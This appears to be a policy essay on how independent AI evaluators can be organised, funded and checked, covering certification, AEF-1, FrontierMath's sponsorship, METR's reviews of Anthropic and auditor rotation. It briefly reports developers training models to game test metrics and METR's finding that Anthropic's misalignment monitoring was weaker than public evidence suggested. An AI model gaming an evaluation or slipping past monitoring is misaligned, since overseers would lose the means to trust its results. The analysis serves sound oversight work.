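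Independent tests also save work, since one laboratory can test a model on 2,000 contract questions more cheaply than 200 law firms can each do it. The result can rule out weak products even if it cannot identify the best one, because a model with a true accuracy of 88% would have almost no chance of passing the 90% requirement above. A law firm could write the certified version and score into its contract with the developer and demand a new test after an update. A regulator could use the same certificate to check an advertising claim without deciding whether the model is "good".

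According to UK AISI, France's INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first which decision their work will inform and which results would change that decision. AITE could make tests designed this way easier to obtain, because a group of hospitals or law firms with suitable data might be able to propose its own task. Bordoloi reports that AITE is limited to image analysis in three fields for now, so a test on contracts would have to wait.

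Critics can answer that few people will read the conditions. A buyer is likely to remember that a model was certified but forget that the certificate covers only version 4.1, without tools, as of March 2027. This mistake is harder to avoid with general-purpose models than with single-purpose products, because a customer can take a model certified for contract questions and use it the same afternoon to draft contracts or give medical advice.

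Certification may also make the test worse. Once sales depend on a pass, developers have a strong reason to train for that test, as Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers did for translation metrics. Small companies might spend money on certificates instead of on fixing faults. If the certified tasks are those easy to score, customers and regulators may give less attention to long conversations, agents and rare but serious failures.

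These objections are strongest against a general label such as "certified AI model" and much weaker against a certificate for one task. The certificate's name could include the task, as in "contract questions, French law", and the certifier could make it expire when the developer changes the model. Customers could still misuse the certificate, but if a developer advertised it as proof of general ability, anyone could check that claim against it.

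## What makes an evaluator independent

A buyer can read the task, version and date on a certificate, but has to trust that the evaluator chose suitable questions and would have reported a failure. For an ordinary product, independence is fairly easy to arrange. A laboratory can buy a kettle, test it on its own premises, publish the result and keep the kettle in case someone disputes the test. With a closed AI model, the developer controls access during the test and can withdraw the tested version afterwards.

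An evaluator may own no shares in the developer and have no staff in common with it, but still depend on it for the test itself. Asking about each kind of dependence separately is more useful than asking whether an evaluator is "independent".

| Part of independence | What to check |
|---|---|
| Choice of test | Can the evaluator choose the model, tasks and scoring without the developer's approval? |
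| Model access | Which version can it test, how much of the model's internals can it see, and who can end the access? |
| Computing | Who owns or pays for the machines, and can that party withdraw them? |
| Money | How much of its income comes from the developer, and could a bad result cost it the next contract? |
| Freedom to publish | Can the developer block, edit or delay the findings? |
| Repetition | Can the evaluator run the same test again in a year? |

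An evaluator can be much more independent in some respects than in others. A university team with its own grant may be free to publish anything, but if it tests a model through a public online interface, it can't look inside the model or stop the developer from replacing the model.

### The AEF-1 standard

*AEF-1* (2025) is the closest thing to a common standard. In it, Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues set minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Its publisher is the AI Evaluator Forum, whose eight founding members include the testing nonprofits METR and SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

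Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise the conditions. An evaluator needs

- technical access that at least lets it put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally access to the model's internals
- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

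The standard also covers transparency about methods. It applies to each evaluation separately, so the same laboratory can meet it in one evaluation and fail it in another.

A campaign could easily publish its answers to these points beside its scores. Some campaigns would do well on access, because an organiser can often reach commercial models through their public interfaces without asking permission, as WMT did. But people can disagree about what words such as "enough" mean, and a standard for single evaluations cannot ensure that the evaluator will still have access when the next model appears. Adan and colleagues add that most of the organisations that drafted such standards already had the necessary infrastructure.

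### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues studied how evaluators obtain that infrastructure. They examined twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, and the role of each member institute in the three joint tests by government AI institutes. For the joint tests, they had 29 records, one for each institute in each test.

One study distinguished design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access. Three researchers coded each African project independently and then settled their differences by discussion.

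The totals for the joint tests are as follows.

| Institutes | Led | Ran models | Designed new parts without leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | All three exercises | All three exercises | – |
| Japan and the United States | One exercise each | The exercise they led | – |
| Australia | Never | Twice | Twice |
| France | Never | Once | Twice |
| South Korea | Never | Once | Once |
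| EU AI Office | Never | Once | Never |
| Kenya | Never | Never | Once |
| Canada | Never | Never | Never |

In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Kenya's role grew from annotating and analysing Kiswahili answers in the February 2025 exercise to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation by July. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, and Kiswahili was among the languages in which the judge models were least reliable. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice the judges' errors but had little control over the scoring.

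Canada's position was similar, so national income alone does not explain the pattern. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role, and Canada may have been happy to specialise in translation and analysis. Seven of the 29 records list no role because the report on the first exercise names only its three leaders.

Among the African projects, teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent. The clearest example is Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages designed by the African research community Masakhane. The team tested models through their developers' online services, using free credits from OpenAI, and several of Uhura's authors worked for OpenAI. The team published independently but could not have continued if the companies had ended its access.

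Only two projects reached "high" independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of high-end processor time, paid for by a foundation grant, to study how much speech data its recognition systems needed. In South Africa, the SAfriSenti team used university computers and paid cloud services to analyse the sentiment of tweets in five languages. Both projects show that a small budget can be enough for some work.

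Adan and colleagues acknowledge that infrastructure and independence are linked partly by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. It also matters that they treat a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but a cloud company's credits as only partly so. That distinction is reasonable because a company can withdraw credits, but grants also run out. Sunbird and SAfriSenti worked with models they had trained or adapted themselves, and neither had to persuade a company to open a closed product. Their success therefore doesn't establish that a laboratory with its own computers could test such a product independently.

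France did fairly well in the joint tests. In the July 2025 exercise, it wrote new tasks and ran its own variants of the tests. An LNE–Inria campaign would need to do this on a larger scale, with computing and access that continue from one edition to the next.

### FrontierMath and its sponsor

An evaluator can control its own tests and still depend on a developer for money. Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its sponsor. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known that OpenAI was funding the work.

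Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions, though Epoch was keeping a separate holdout set for independent checks. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, called the lack of transparency a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

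The sponsorship paid for a test that few others would have funded, and Epoch and its mathematicians still chose the problems. The secrecy and the reliance on a verbal promise were more serious failures than the sponsorship itself. Until December, readers had no reason to ask whether the company with the best score had also seen the answers.

Epoch could at least repeat the test. In April 2025 it ran the released version of o3, which scored about 10%, far below OpenAI's figure. The gap does not prove that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and the two tests covered different sets of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had announced. But a buyer who knew only OpenAI's figure would have expected too much of the released model.

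For FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch withheld 20 of the 48 problems from OpenAI. In Epoch's test, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the withheld problems (50%) and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see (18%). If OpenAI had trained the model on the answers, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. The gap of 32 percentage points has a standard error of about 13, so the withheld problems may have been easier.

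A holdout set is an easy and useful check, but it can miss some advantages. A sponsor that sees 28 problems learns their style and subjects, and can train its model on similar ones. That could raise the model's scores on both the problems the sponsor saw and the holdout set, so comparing the two scores would not expose its advantage over competitors that had seen none of the problems.

### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

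Another difficulty is that METR, in its work with Anthropic, has to rely on information that its readers cannot see. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* describes METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and it says that nobody should call the work an audit.

By 2026, METR was publishing detailed criticism. In May, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because of a weak staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests. METR published both its original review and a version updated for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see what had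 changed.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment is the possibility that a model acts against its developer's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

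METR based this review on Anthropic's internal report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of METR's review could not check the examples themselves.

METR published a second assessment in November, after Anthropic changed the terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

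| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other private data |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Although access was better, less of the evidence was public. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists in general terms the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk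 from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

The right to report a redaction is important because, without it, readers can't tell a heavily edited report from a complete one. If an evaluator can say that it relied on evidence the company removed, readers can lower their confidence accordingly. But Anthropic still decides whether a passage belongs to one of the categories it may redact, and no neutral party settles disagreements.

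In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR's staff would probably fail the conflict-of-interest rules for financial auditors, that METR is too small, and that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it.

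METR can publish a criticism, but it can't stop a release or compel Anthropic to keep the access open. Its public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it doesn't merely approve what it is given, but they are limited evidence because METR accepted the central claim, that the risk was low, in all three reviews. An honest evaluator would also accept that claim if it were true, so the outcomes alone can't settle how independent METR is.

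### Does good testing require close contact?

Developers can reasonably object that an evaluator working apart from them will test badly. It may choose the wrong settings, mistake a software fault for a lack of ability, or fail to find what the model can do. OpenAI's own adapter, for example, greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Jurkovic and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their October review, which they describe as relatively lightweight because they had only a report to work from.

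The objection is a reason to work with the developer's engineers, but not to let the developer control the evaluation. A developer can explain how to connect tools, supply an adapter and help find bugs without seeing the secret questions or approving the report. The evaluator can finish this work on practice questions, then freeze the set-up and run the final test alone. It should publish a record of the help it received and, where possible, the score without that help.

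Some contact with developers still creates loyalties that written rules don't remove. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that contracts should require evaluators to declare financial, professional and personal conflicts, and that evaluators should rotate between engagements. It also warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the assessment. Rotation is difficult because each new team needs time to learn the developer's systems, and few people have the necessary skills.

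Confidentiality is another drawback of contact with developers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer, but fewer colleagues can check the work for mistakes.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison is useful but limited, because bank examiners represent a public authority and a bank can't remove them if it dislikes their findings, whereas an AI company that invites a nonprofit into its offices can end the arrangement. The analogy would be closer if a law required the company to provide access.

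### Paying and choosing the evaluator

Suppose a laboratory charges a developer €200,000 for a yearly test and hopes to keep the contract for four more years. A failing result puts €800,000 of future income at risk, because the developer can go to another laboratory. Knowing this can make the laboratory lenient, even without a bribe.

Public funding would remove this pressure and could pay for tests that no company wants. It would also expose the evaluator to the interests of the government that pays and to budget cuts, which have already affected French metrology. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Governments may welcome the suggestions, but they would be unwise to let a company under evaluation write the rules.

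Developers could instead pay into a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and small to support the work, and proposes an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, would provide the initial money. A pooled fund would make each evaluator less dependent on any one company, but the developers would still be paying as a group and might all prefer lenient tests. MLCommons faces the same problem with its members. A compulsory fee fixed for several years and managed by someone else would give developers less influence but would require legislation.

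Pooling also does not determine who chooses the evaluator. If a central body assigned one of ten laboratories at random each year, the laboratory in the example would have a one-in-ten chance of getting the same client next time, whatever it had reported, so it could no longer win business by being lenient.

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) cites a field experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat that supports this idea. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, with one in which auditors were assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and occasionally had their readings checked. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report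 a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so its results do not isolate the effect of random assignment. Pollution is also easier to measure than a language model's abilities. An auditor can sample a chimney with standard equipment, but very few laboratories can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Choosing at random among unqualified evaluators would produce honest but poor reports. Random assignment therefore works only among laboratories competent in the subject, and if only two qualify, the developer will soon know both well.

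### Protecting access

Researchers who look for faults without an invitation can lose their accounts or face legal threats, as Adan and colleagues note. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a workshop called for legal protection for third-party evaluators. A safe harbour, for instance, would bar a company from suing or suspending researchers who follow agreed rules. It is difficult to write those rules so that they protect researchers but not attackers who claim to be researchers. A safe harbour would also do little for evaluators whom a company quietly stops inviting.

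Evaluators also need technical access. Tlaie and Farrell describe a range from black-box access, in which the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, through "grey-box" access to some internal data, to full access. An intermediate arrangement, in which evaluators can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it, would suit many evaluations because it reduces the risk of theft. Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure is especially important for risks that tests through an online interface cannot detect.

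The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by a former OpenAI policy chief, has proposed a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) compares the lowest level, third-party testing with limited access, to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. Publishing an audit's level would help buyers, provided they did not take the auditor's deep access as a sign that the model had done well.

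Tlaie and Farrell considered work on the developer's premises unfeasible for the time being, but METR's team at Anthropic shows that at least one company can now arrange it. However, the evaluator works on the company's equipment, and outsiders cannot repeat its tests. Similarly, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said in a talk reported by EconoTimes that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. A laboratory can keep a copy of a downloadable model. For a closed model, the contract would have to require the developer to preserve the tested version and make it available again, for example for two years.

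### Checking the evaluators

Accreditation would spare buyers from judging each laboratory themselves. Paskov and colleagues proposed that their EU taskforce vet evaluators, review them periodically, and set rules for their conduct, following the model of the US board that oversees financial auditors. Such schemes remain rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on evaluation and found that 90 provide for self-assessment, while only 30 allow evaluation by an independent third party. The most explicit certification scheme in the sample, in Dubai's international financial centre, relies on a data protection commissioner's existing power to accredit certifiers.

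An accreditor can easily check a laboratory's accounts, staff and records, but it is harder to confirm that the laboratory's tests are sound when specialists have not agreed on the right methods. Large consultancies can also afford accreditation more easily than a university team or a new institute in a poorer country. Making accreditation compulsory too early could leave the market to a few firms that all depend on the same developers.

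Comparisons between laboratories test the work more directly. If a second laboratory retests a random 10% of certified models, a laboratory that slants five reports in a year has a 1 − 0.9⁵ chance, or about 41%, of having at least one of them retested. This is expensive because each check repeats a full evaluation.

A retest will not catch every bias either. If two laboratories each ask 2,000 questions of their own and the model's true accuracy is about 90%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. A lenient laboratory that adds two points would barely stand out in a single comparison, but it would become obvious over ten. Honest laboratories can also disagree by far more than two points, as Korea's and Singapore's institutes did, so they would have to compare their methods before blaming a gap on leniency.

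### Government evaluators have interests too

A public institute does not depend on developers for contracts, and a law can give it access that no nonprofit could demand. This makes it a strong candidate to run a certifying campaign. But governments also want a domestic AI industry and often buy the products they test. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a government that uses the results to decide its own purchases may be a second party rather than an independent third party.

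Some evaluators state their aims openly. In 2023, NIST created a consortium of more than 280 organisations to support its AI safety institute. It has since refocused the consortium on moving technology from development to adoption "in close partnership with U.S. industry". NIST's latest text challenge accepts only models from the United States. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to "trusted adoption" of advanced AI. An evaluator that wants people to adopt a technology can still measure it accurately, but it may be slower to publish results that would discourage adoption.

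In France, the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise helps to steer INESIA. People could therefore suspect a campaign run by INESIA's members of favouring French models, even if the tests were fair. A second concern is that LNE earns most of its income commercially. The organisers could reduce both concerns by fixing the tasks and pass marks before they knew the entrants, publishing every result, and asking a foreign institute to retest a random sample that always included at least one French model.
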